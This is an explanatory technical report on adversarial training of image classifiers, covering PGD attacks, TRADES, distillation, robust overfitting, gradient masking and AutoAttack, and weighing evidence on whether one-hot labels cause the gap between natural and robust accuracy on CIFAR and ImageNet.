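# Natural and robust accuracy in adversarially trained image classifiers, and whether one-hot labels explain the gap

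## What do natural accuracy, robust accuracy and soft labels mean?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Networks that do this very well on ordinary photographs fail on photographs that someone has deliberately altered, even when the changes to the pixels are too small for a person to notice. The defence that has best withstood independent attack is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered pictures instead of, or alongside, the originals. A network trained this way classifies fewer ordinary pictures correctly than a normally trained one, and its accuracy on altered pictures is far lower still.

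Researchers disagree about why adversarially trained classifiers lose accuracy. Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, argue that the training labels are one of the main causes, because each label assigns a picture entirely to one class even when the picture is ambiguous. Judging that claim requires knowing how training uses the labels and which of two losses of accuracy the claim is about.

Most of the evidence comes from three public collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as automobile and truck. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in a hundred classes. The usual version of ImageNet has larger pictures in a thousand classes. Natural accuracy, or clean accuracy, is the share of unaltered test pictures that a network classifies correctly.

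### Logits, cross-entropy and labels

For each picture a network produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits (6, 2, 0), the probabilities are about (0.980, 0.018, 0.002), and the network's prediction is the first class.

Training needs a target to compare these probabilities with. A one-hot label is a target that gives probability 1 to one class and 0 to all the others; a soft label spreads the probability over several classes. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy between the target $y$ and the output $p$:

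$$H(y,p) = -\sum_i y_i \log p_i$$

With a one-hot label, the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability of the labelled class. In the example this is about 0.02, and it approaches zero only as the first logit's lead over the others grows without bound. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is $p_i - y_i$, so under the one-hot label (1, 0, 0), training raises the first logit and lowers the other two, however confident the network already is. If the label is (0.9, 0.1, 0) instead, the derivatives are about (0.080, −0.082, 0.002), so training lowers the first logit and raises the second. Cross-entropy with a soft label is lowest when the output equals the label, because the derivatives are then zero.

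An image's true label distribution is the probability of each class given that image. It is almost one-hot for a sharp photograph of a truck, but it may be spread across several classes for a blurred vehicle, in which case a one-hot label misrepresents it.

### Adversarial examples and the PGD attack

An adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of a correctly classified picture that the network gets wrong. Researchers usually limit how much any single pixel value can change, and they call this limit epsilon. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the customary limit is 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet, so on CIFAR the attacker may move each colour value up or down by at most 8 steps. The permitted copies of a picture $x$ form a small box around it. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the strongest attack tried finds no adversarial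 example inside that box. Robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy, because a picture that the network misclassifies without any attack also counts as a failure.

The standard way to search the box is projected gradient descent, PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence. It assumes that the attacker has the network itself, weights included, and runs as follows:

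1. Start from a random point in the box around the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss, using only the sign of the gradient and not its size.
4. Clip any value that has left the box back to its edge, and repeat from step 2.

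One round is $x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$, where $\alpha$ denotes the step size, $\Pi$ the clipping, and $\theta$ the network's weights. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of the full permitted size.

Measured robust accuracy depends a good deal on how hard the attacker searches. One CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of the clean test pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

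### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Normal training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training asks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small, where the worst case ranges over all the permitted perturbations $\delta$ of each picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

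The inner maximisation is an attack and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD is used to approximate it. Each training step runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed pictures. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8. They trusted this approximation for two reasons. First, PGD runs from many random starting points ended at different perturbed pictures but very similar loss values, which suggests that much worse pictures are at least hard to find by following gradients. Second, Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that the gradient at the worst-case point is a valid direction for the outer problem, though the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks.

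The label $y$ in the formula is the label of the original picture. The perturbed copy inherits it, one-hot and unchanged.

### TRADES, and where it uses the label

The main alternative to this objective is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from an identity. A network fails on a picture under attack either because it misclassifies the clean picture, or because it classifies the clean picture correctly but a decision boundary passes within reach of the attacker. The robust error is therefore the sum of the natural error and what they call the boundary error. Their training loss gives each part its own term:

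$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \mathcal{L}(f(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x), f(x')) \,\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second penalizes any difference between the network's predictions for the clean picture and the perturbed copy, with weight $\beta$ (Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ instead). The usual measure of that difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out the version with this measure.

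Only the first term contains the label $y$. The second compares two of the network's own outputs, and the attack inside it perturbs the picture to make those outputs differ as much as possible, without using $y$. As Zhang and colleagues pointed out, the second term can therefore be computed on unlabeled pictures.

Plain adversarial training applies the one-hot label directly to the perturbed picture, which pushes the network towards full certainty there. TRADES applies the label only to the clean picture and trains the network to match its prediction for the perturbed copy to its prediction for the original. The label still affects the perturbed copy indirectly, because the network learns its clean predictions from labels. But softening the labels is a different intervention in each method, so evidence from one about whether labels cause the gap does not automatically apply to the other.

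### Distillation and temperature

One common source of soft labels is another network. In distillation, a student network learns to match the output probabilities of a trained teacher network. In the classic paper on the method, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted to compress large models into small ones. They argued that the probabilities a teacher gives to the wrong classes are informative. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot, and a one-hot label omits this difference.

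The trouble is that a well-trained teacher is so confident that these probabilities are nearly zero and hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The logits (6, 2, 0) give about (0.980, 0.018, 0.002) at temperature 1, as before, and about (0.571, 0.257, 0.172) at temperature 5. The order of the classes is unchanged, but the second class now has enough weight to influence the student. As the temperature rises further, all three probabilities approach one third and the differences between the wrong classes shrink again.

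In the original method, the student also uses the high temperature during training and returns to temperature 1 afterwards. When the correct labels are available, the loss is a weighted average of two cross-entropies, one with the teacher's soft labels at temperature $T$ and one with the correct labels at temperature 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the second. They also multiplied the soft-label term by $T^2$, because its gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T^2$ at high temperatures. The gradient is $(q_i - p_i)/T$, where $q$ and $p$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and the difference $q_i - p_i$ itself shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$. Without the correction, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

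Soft labels of this kind can carry a lot of information. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained on the ordinary labels without regularisation, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs at temperature 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the pictures used for distillation. After they corrected the bias term for the missing class, the student misclassified only 14 of the 1,010 threes in the test set.

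A soft label does not necessarily describe the picture more accurately. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) suggests that if a teacher assigns high probability to several classes, the picture may lie close to the boundary between them. But the 0.571 in the example above came from a network that was 98% sure, and only the divisor changed. Softness may even have no connection with the picture. Label smoothing, a common technique, moves a small, fixed amount of probability from the labelled class to all classes equally. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes that this is equivalent to distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability for every input. If smoothing helped as much as a good teacher does, the reason would probably not be that the labels described ambiguous pictures more accurately.

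### Two gaps

"The gap between natural and robust accuracy" can refer to two things, so this report gives them separate names. The clean-accuracy drop is the natural accuracy of a normally trained network minus that of a comparable adversarially trained one. The natural-robust gap is a single network's natural accuracy minus its own robust accuracy, which equals what Zhang and colleagues call the boundary error.

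In CIFAR-10 experiments with TRADES, the gap between natural and robust accuracy narrowed as the drop in natural accuracy from robust training grew. A normally trained WRN-34-10, a wide residual network that is standard in this field, reached 95.29% natural accuracy. With TRADES at $\beta = 1$, the same type of network reached 88.64% natural accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy against twenty steps of PGD, which is a drop of 6.65 points and a gap of 39.50 points. With $\beta = 6$, the accuracies were 84.92% and 56.61%, so the drop was 10.37 points and the gap 28.31. Raising $\beta$ narrowed the gap by more than eleven points but increased the drop by almost four, so whether the change looks like an improvement depends on which measure is reported.

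A narrow gap between natural and robust accuracy is not valuable in itself. A network that gives the same answer for every picture scores 10% on CIFAR-10 with or without an attack, so its gap is zero. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks learned to predict one fixed class in this way. By contrast, one older regularisation method in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues kept 95.34% natural accuracy but had 0% robust accuracy. It lost no natural accuracy, yet its gap was 95.34 percentage points. Changing the labels might affect the loss of natural accuracy, the gap, both or neither, so a claim about one is not evidence about the other.

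### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely hurts. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it can hurt in adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured the robust error on the test set after each epoch. The error was 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. They also found it on CIFAR-100, where the robust test error rose from 71.9% at its lowest to 78.6% at the end, and on ImageNet, where it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. It occurred with TRADES too, whose error rose from 44.1% to 50.6% in their own run.

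The published TRADES result, a robust error of 43.4%, came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues also stopped plain adversarial training early, using the same architecture and attack as the TRADES paper, they got a robust error of 42.3%. The apparent advantage of the TRADES loss function therefore came mostly from early stopping. They argued that the same is true of virtually all the algorithmic gains reported up to then.

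Choosing the early checkpoint by its test score leaks information from the test set. Rice and colleagues found that choosing it by its score on 1,000 training images held back for validation works almost as well. On a smaller network, this gave a robust error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

Soft labels restrain a network's confidence and may well slow its overfitting. Comparing a network trained on soft labels with a one-hot baseline at the last epoch could therefore overstate the benefit of soft labels by up to eight points, since early stopping alone would produce the same gain.

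### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

PGD needs a useful gradient to succeed. Some defences deprive the attacker of one without removing the adversarial examples, a defect called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and attacks designed to overcome it broke six of them completely and the seventh partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on gradient masking.

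Athalye and colleagues also listed five reasons to suspect masking: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without gradient access beats one with it, an attack with no perturbation limit fails to reach 100% success, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss, or a much larger perturbation limit does not make attacks much more successful.

Temperature is a direct route into this problem. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the picture is

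$$\nabla_x H = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i ,$$

and every factor in front of a logit's gradient vanishes as $p_y$ approaches 1. Suppose that a student trains at temperature 5 and learns logits (30, 10, 0). During training the division by 5 turns them into the familiar (6, 2, 0). At test time the temperature is 1 again, and the second class now has a probability of about two billionths. The ranking of the classes is the same for every picture, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before, but the gradient has all but disappeared, and once rounding turns its entries into exact zeros PGD has no direction to follow. An early defence, which *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed, trained both teacher and student at a high temperature. Rice and colleagues list it among the defences that stronger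 attacks later defeated.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how large the resulting error can be. One CIFAR-10 network it evaluated had a natural accuracy of 81.30%, and an improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced this only to 79.67%. The attack failed because the network's logits were very large. Dividing them by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, was enough to make PGD work again. The full set of attacks reduced the network's robust accuracy to 40.22%.

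That set is AutoAttack, which has become the standard measure. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody can tune them badly:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with large steps and halves them, returning to the best point found so far, whenever progress stalls;
- the same procedure on a different loss, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction;
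- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and proceeds by random search, with 5,000 queries per picture.

The loss in the second attack solves the problem of scale. In its basic form, it subtracts the highest wrong logit from the correct one and divides the result by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits. If the first logit is the correct one, the ratio is 4/6 for (6, 2, 0) and 20/30 for (30, 10, 0), which are equal, so a defence gains nothing by scaling up its logits. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

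Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten points lower for 13. The robust accuracy of the TRADES network with 84.92% natural accuracy fell from a reported 56.43% to 53.08%, which widens its natural-robust gap to 31.84 points. Most adversarially trained networks lost a few points, while the largest drops were among other kinds of defence. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than a definitive one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, accordingly lists both the AutoAttack accuracy of each model and its best known accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

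### What a fair test of a label remedy needs

A comparison meant to test the effect of labels should change only the labels. The network, training pictures, loss, training attack, learning-rate schedule and rule for choosing a checkpoint all have to stay the same. Rice and colleagues showed that the checkpoint rule alone can account for a well-known improvement. Robust accuracy should be measured with AutoAttack or something at least as strong, because soft labels and temperatures change the scale of the logits, which makes a plain PGD evaluation unreliable. Papers also have to report both natural and robust accuracy, along with the natural accuracy of a normally trained network of the same kind, so that readers can work out both gaps.

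Even then a single pair of numbers can mislead. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $\beta$ and tested it with twenty steps of PGD. Five of the ten give the shape of the curve (the last column is a subtraction):

| Weight $\beta$ | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Natural-robust gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
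| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

Every row uses the same one-hot labels. Suppose that softening the labels at $\beta = 1$ gave 85.2% natural and 46.0% robust accuracy. Compared with the row for $\beta = 1$, robust accuracy would be higher and the gap narrower, with a modest loss of natural accuracy. But the row for $\beta = 2$ has the same natural accuracy and two points more robust accuracy, so raising $\beta$ would have worked better than softening the labels. To show that labels matter, an experiment has to trace the whole curve with each kind of label and find that the new labels give more robust accuracy at equal natural accuracy. The difference also has to exceed the variation between repeated runs, which in these experiments was mostly a few tenths of a point but reached 1.17 points of robust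 accuracy at the smallest $\beta$.

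## How large is the gap, and how far do more data and larger networks close it?

Papers on adversarial training report a network's natural and robust accuracy, which is enough to calculate the natural-robust gap. Calculating the clean-accuracy drop also requires the same network's clean accuracy after normal training, which papers rarely report. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, looked up this figure for the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench.

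### Both losses across 186 models

Bunzel took each model's natural accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy from the leaderboard and compared the natural accuracy with several reference values. The most informative is the accuracy of a normally trained network with the same architecture, which Bunzel looked up by hand in public model collections and the papers that introduced the architectures. Another is the accuracy of the best normally trained model on Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. The table gives mean accuracies in percent and the other means, including the gap, in percentage points.

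| Dataset and limit | Models | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural-robust gap | Drop against matched architecture | Drop against best normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 34.05 | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 34.49 | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 26.43 | 8.52 | 17.88 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap is more than four times the matched drop, so fully explaining the drop would still leave most of the accuracy lost under attack unexplained.

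The remaining 20 models are CIFAR-10 networks tested against a different attack, which may change single pixels by more than 8/255 but must keep the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation below 0.5. This attack is weaker, and both losses are smaller. The mean drop against matched architectures is 3.50 points, and the gap is 15.43 points. The ImageNet figures also benefit from a weaker attack, with a limit half the 8/255 used for the other CIFAR models, so they do not show that ImageNet is the easier dataset.

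These means cover models from several years, including weak ones. The mean natural accuracy of robust models on ImageNet rose from 60.25% for 2020 models to 77.35% for 2024 models. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 84.56% to 91.42% over the same period.

### Which normal network is comparable?

The drop against the best normal model is larger because it also includes differences in architecture and training data. Robustness researchers mostly use wide residual networks on CIFAR. A normally trained WRN-28-10 reaches 96.00% on CIFAR-10, while the best model on Papers with Code reaches 99.50%. About 4.4 of the 12.01 points on CIFAR-10 are unrelated to adversarial training. On ImageNet, matching the architecture removes more than half of the 17.88 points. The best normal model there is CoCa, a foundation model for images and text, at 91.00%. Bunzel also computed the reference accuracies without models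 that used extra training data, but the best ImageNet figure stayed at 91.00%, so CoCa probably wasn't flagged on the website as using extra data.

Only 90 of the 186 models had an exact match. For another 94, Bunzel used the published accuracy of a related architecture as a proxy, and the remaining two had no match. All the ImageNet matches are exact. On CIFAR-10, the proxies change the mean drop only slightly, from 7.92 points over the 41 exact matches to 7.59 over all 96. If anything, they make the drop look too small, because the proxy for the very large WRN-70-16 is a WRN-40-8 with 95.34% accuracy, and even the WRN-28-10, which is smaller than the WRN-70-16, is more accurate than that.

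On CIFAR-100, the proxies distort the result. The mean drop is 13.96 points over the ten exact matches and 17.47 over all 38 models, and part of the difference looks like an error. Bunzel places a WRN-70-16 with 75.13% natural accuracy 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies that the proxy scored 95.34%. That is the WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas a normally trained WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The largest matched drop on CIFAR-100, 34.48 points for another WRN-70-16 with 60.86% natural accuracy, implies the same reference. RobustBench has at least six WRN-70-16 networks for this dataset. If all six have the wrong reference, replacing it with 80.75% would lower the mean drop over all 38 models to about 15.2 points. The figure of 13.96 is safer, though it is based on ten models.

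Even when the architectures match, the gap is uncertain by about a percentage point, because recipes for normal training differ. The normally trained WRN-28-10 on RobustBench has 94.78% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.22 points lower than Bunzel's reference for the same architecture.

### The leading models

The best current models are a better guide than averages to what is possible now. In spring 2026, the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was a WRN-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The top CIFAR-100 model was a WRN-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), and the top ImageNet model was a Swin-L, a large transformer network for images, from *MIMIR* (2023). The accuracies below come from the model tables in *RobustBench*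 (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues).

| Dataset | Leading network | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Natural-robust gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 19.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.66 | 32.56 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 | 18.94 |

In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the same three models as number one. But the leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, and it covers only submitted models that meet its rules, so stronger models may exist elsewhere.

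Bunzel lists different top models on all three datasets because VanillaBench ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy alone. One of them is a network from *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds an operation to the features of an already trained network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% under an attack that computes gradients using a smooth approximation of an operation that is hard to differentiate. RobustBench ranks the model by the lower figure. The corresponding corrections are about 2.5 points on CIFAR-100 and about 3 points on ImageNet.

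*MixedNUTS* (2024) avoids some of the drop in natural accuracy without any new training by combining the outputs of a robust classifier and a non-robust one. Croce and colleagues report that the combination has 83.08% natural and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. That is 7.86 points more natural accuracy and 0.86 points less robust accuracy than the leading single network, but it requires running a second network. The gap between natural and robust accuracy grows to 41.28 points, although most users would prefer the combination.

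### More training pictures

More data is the oldest proposed remedy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust classification has a larger sample complexity than ordinary classification, meaning a network needs more training examples to reach a given accuracy on new pictures. Robust overfitting is consistent with this, since without fresh examples a network can start to memorise the attacked ones.

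In 2019, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues added unlabelled pictures to the training set in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Their WRN-28-10 has 89.69% natural and 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench. The original TRADES network, from the same year and trained without extra data, has 84.92% and 53.08%. The networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison is rough, but the network trained with extra data is about five points higher in natural accuracy and six in robust accuracy, while its gap is less than two points narrower (30.16 against 31.84).

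Extra photographs are not always available, so Wang and colleagues generated pictures with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. The model had been trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set and could generate pictures of a given class. Each of the classifier's training batches mixed original and generated pictures in a fixed ratio, and the number of training steps per epoch stayed the same however many pictures were generated. Any improvement therefore came from greater variety in the pictures rather than extra computation.

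The following results are for a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs and evaluated with AutoAttack. Natural accuracy is the highest value at any epoch, so the gaps in the last column may be slightly too large.

| Generated pictures | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint (%) | Robust accuracy, last epoch (%) | Natural-robust gap, best checkpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.55 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 30.18 |
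| 100,000 | 88.20 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 29.35 |
| 200,000 | 89.71 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 29.80 |
| 500,000 | 90.76 | 62.76 | 62.77 | 28.00 |
| 1 million | 91.13 | 63.35 | 63.50 | 27.78 |
| 50 million | 91.24 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 26.71 |

Half a million generated images were enough to eliminate robust overfitting, which had lowered robust accuracy by nine points without them. With 50 million, robust accuracy was about ten points higher than that of the best early-stopped network. The extra data also more than halved the drop in clean accuracy relative to a normally trained WRN-28-10 (96.00%), from 11.45 to 4.76 points. The gap between natural and robust accuracy shrank by only 3.47 points, because natural accuracy rose by 6.69 points while robust accuracy rose by 10.16.

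That comparison slightly favors adversarial training, because the normally trained network had no generated pictures. They might have improved its accuracy too, in which case the true drop is larger than 4.76 points.

The quality of the generated pictures also mattered. FID, the usual measure, compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. When Wang and colleagues ran the diffusion model for five steps, the FID was 35.54, and training with a million generated pictures gave 88.92% natural and 57.78% robust accuracy. With twenty steps, the FID fell to 1.82 and the accuracies rose to 91.12% and 63.35%.

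At 400 epochs, increasing the number of generated pictures from half a million to 50 million added less than two points of robust accuracy. With 20 million generated pictures and a larger batch, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. But without generated pictures, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

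The results on CIFAR-100 are less encouraging. An earlier WRN-70-16 trained without generated data had 60.86% natural and 30.03% robust accuracy. The WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, trained with 50 million generated images and for ten times as many epochs, had 14.4 points more natural accuracy and 12.6 points more robust accuracy, so its gap was almost two points wider. The gap also widened in their smaller network, from 32.41 points with 1 million generated images to 33.75 points in a longer run with 50 million.

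### Larger networks

Network size affects CIFAR-10 accuracy differently from data, raising robust accuracy more than natural accuracy. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), trained three networks with 100 million generated pictures each, and RobustBench lists all three. The smallest, a PreActResNet-18, has 87.35% natural and 58.50% robust accuracy. A WRN-28-10 has 87.50% and 63.38%, and a WRN-70-16 has 88.74% and 66.10%. From the smallest to the largest, natural accuracy rises by 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 7.6, which narrows the gap from 28.85 to 22.64 points. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced a WRN-28-10 with a WRN-70-16 and kept the same million pictures, batch size and number of epochs. Natural accuracy rose by 0.86 points and robust accuracy by 2.19.

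ImageNet offers examples in both directions among the models that Croce and colleagues list:

- *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) trained ConvNeXt networks, a modern convolutional design, in four sizes. From the smallest to the largest, natural accuracy rises from 72.72% to 77.00% and robust accuracy from 49.46% to 57.70%, and the gap narrows from 23.26 to 19.30 points.
- *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) used older residual networks. Its ResNet-18 has 52.92% natural and 25.32% robust accuracy, while its much larger WRN-50-2 has 68.46% and 38.14%. Here the gap widens with size, from 27.60 to 30.32 points.

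A plausible reason is that the networks differed in how much their natural accuracy could still improve. The small ResNet-18 misclassified nearly half of the clean images. A larger network could correct many of those errors, but some of the images it newly classified correctly were still misclassified under attack. The ConvNeXt networks started from a higher natural accuracy and gained mostly in robustness. The same reasoning fits CIFAR-100, where natural accuracy was still rising quickly.

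### Which labels did these recipes use?

If one-hot labels tightly limit what robust training can achieve, adding more pictures with one-hot labels should not help much. The best recipes come close to testing this. Wang and colleagues labelled each generated picture with the class they had requested from the diffusion model, then applied label smoothing of 0.1. Under the usual definition, this assigns 0.91 to that class and 0.01 to each of the other nine, whatever the picture shows.

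They also repeated the experiment with different amounts of smoothing, using a WRN-28-10 and a million generated pictures:

| Label smoothing | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Natural-robust gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-hot) | 90.40 | 62.83 | 27.57 |
| 0.1 | 91.12 | 63.35 | 27.77 |
| 0.2 | 91.23 | 63.27 | 27.96 |
| 0.4 | 90.82 | 62.87 | 27.95 |

With generated images and purely one-hot labels, the network still reached 90.40% natural accuracy and 62.83% robust accuracy. These are nearly six and more than eight points higher, respectively, than the smoothed recipe achieved without generated images. Label smoothing of 0.1 added another 0.72 points of natural accuracy and 0.52 points of robust accuracy, so the gap widened by 0.20 points.

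The half-point gain in robustness is probably real. Robust accuracy varied by only 0.12 points across five runs with label smoothing of 0.1, and the gain remains when natural accuracy is held equal. Wang and colleagues varied the TRADES weight $\beta$ in a separate series with the same smoothing. At $\beta = 7$, natural accuracy was 90.39%, almost the same as that of the one-hot network at $\beta = 5$, and robust accuracy was 63.29%, 0.46 points higher than the one-hot network's. Smoothing therefore improved the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy, but by a small fraction of what the additional images did.

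This counts against the strong form of the label explanation, in which one-hot targets themselves prevent high accuracy. A weaker form survives, because many one-hot labels can do the work of a soft one. Suppose that a network sees a large number of nearly identical ambiguous pictures, and that a share $q$ of them has the label "cat" while the rest have the label "dog". The average cross-entropy is

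$$-q\log p_{\text{cat}} - (1-q)\log p_{\text{dog}},$$

which is exactly the loss for a single picture with the soft label $(q, 1-q)$. A diffusion model that sometimes draws a dog-like cat and sometimes a cat-like dog could supply such pairs. With 50,000 photographs the network rarely sees enough similar pictures for this averaging to work, so one-hot labels might do more harm on the original dataset than in these experiments.

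To make their set of one million pictures, Wang and colleagues generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that a normally trained network scored highest. This may have removed many ambiguous pictures. Training on five million unselected pictures gave about the same natural accuracy and 0.70 points more robust accuracy, so removing ambiguous pictures cannot explain the benefit of generated data.

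In the second result, the diffusion model did not take a class as input, so the labels for its images had to come from another source. The best run with these images reached 89.76% natural and 62.45% robust accuracy. Class-conditional images generated in only ten steps had a slightly worse FID (2.48 against 1.96) but gave 90.96% natural and 62.81% robust accuracy. Image quality therefore does not explain the gain, but more accurate labels might, mainly for natural accuracy.

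### How far could scaling go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict what still more data and larger networks would achieve on CIFAR-10. They trained wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training pictures $D$. For generated pictures as good as real ones (an FID of zero), their main version is

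$$L(N,D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48 .$$

The loss $L$ is the TRADES loss on the test set. The first term shrinks slowly as the network grows, and the second shrinks slowly as the dataset grows. Using ten times as many images reduces the second term by only about 41%. The constant 0.48 remains no matter how large the network and dataset are.

Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss $L$ into accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results, roughly $1.26 - 0.75L$. Inserting the constant 0.48 for $L$ gives a robust accuracy of about 90% as the limit for an infinitely large network with unlimited perfect data. For one of their best actual generators, with an FID of 1.76, the constant rises to 0.56 and the limit falls to about 84%. A second formula, which treats picture quality differently, has a constant of 0.52 for perfect pictures, which gives about 87%. All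 three figures extrapolate far beyond the networks the team trained, the best of which stayed below 74% against AutoAttack.

According to the formulas, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, with 93.25% natural and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a WRN-82-8 with less than a third of the parameters reached 93.11% and 71.59% after training on more images. The current CIFAR-10 leader was trained with more computation. It has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million samples, 300 million of them unique generated images. Its natural accuracy is 0.43 points higher than that of the WRN-70-16, and its robust accuracy is 3.02 points higher.

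Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES with $\beta = 5$ and label smoothing of 0.1, as Wang and colleagues had done. Their robust accuracy kept rising while the labelling rule stayed the same, but they did not vary the smoothing, so we cannot tell from their results how much the labels contributed to the gains.

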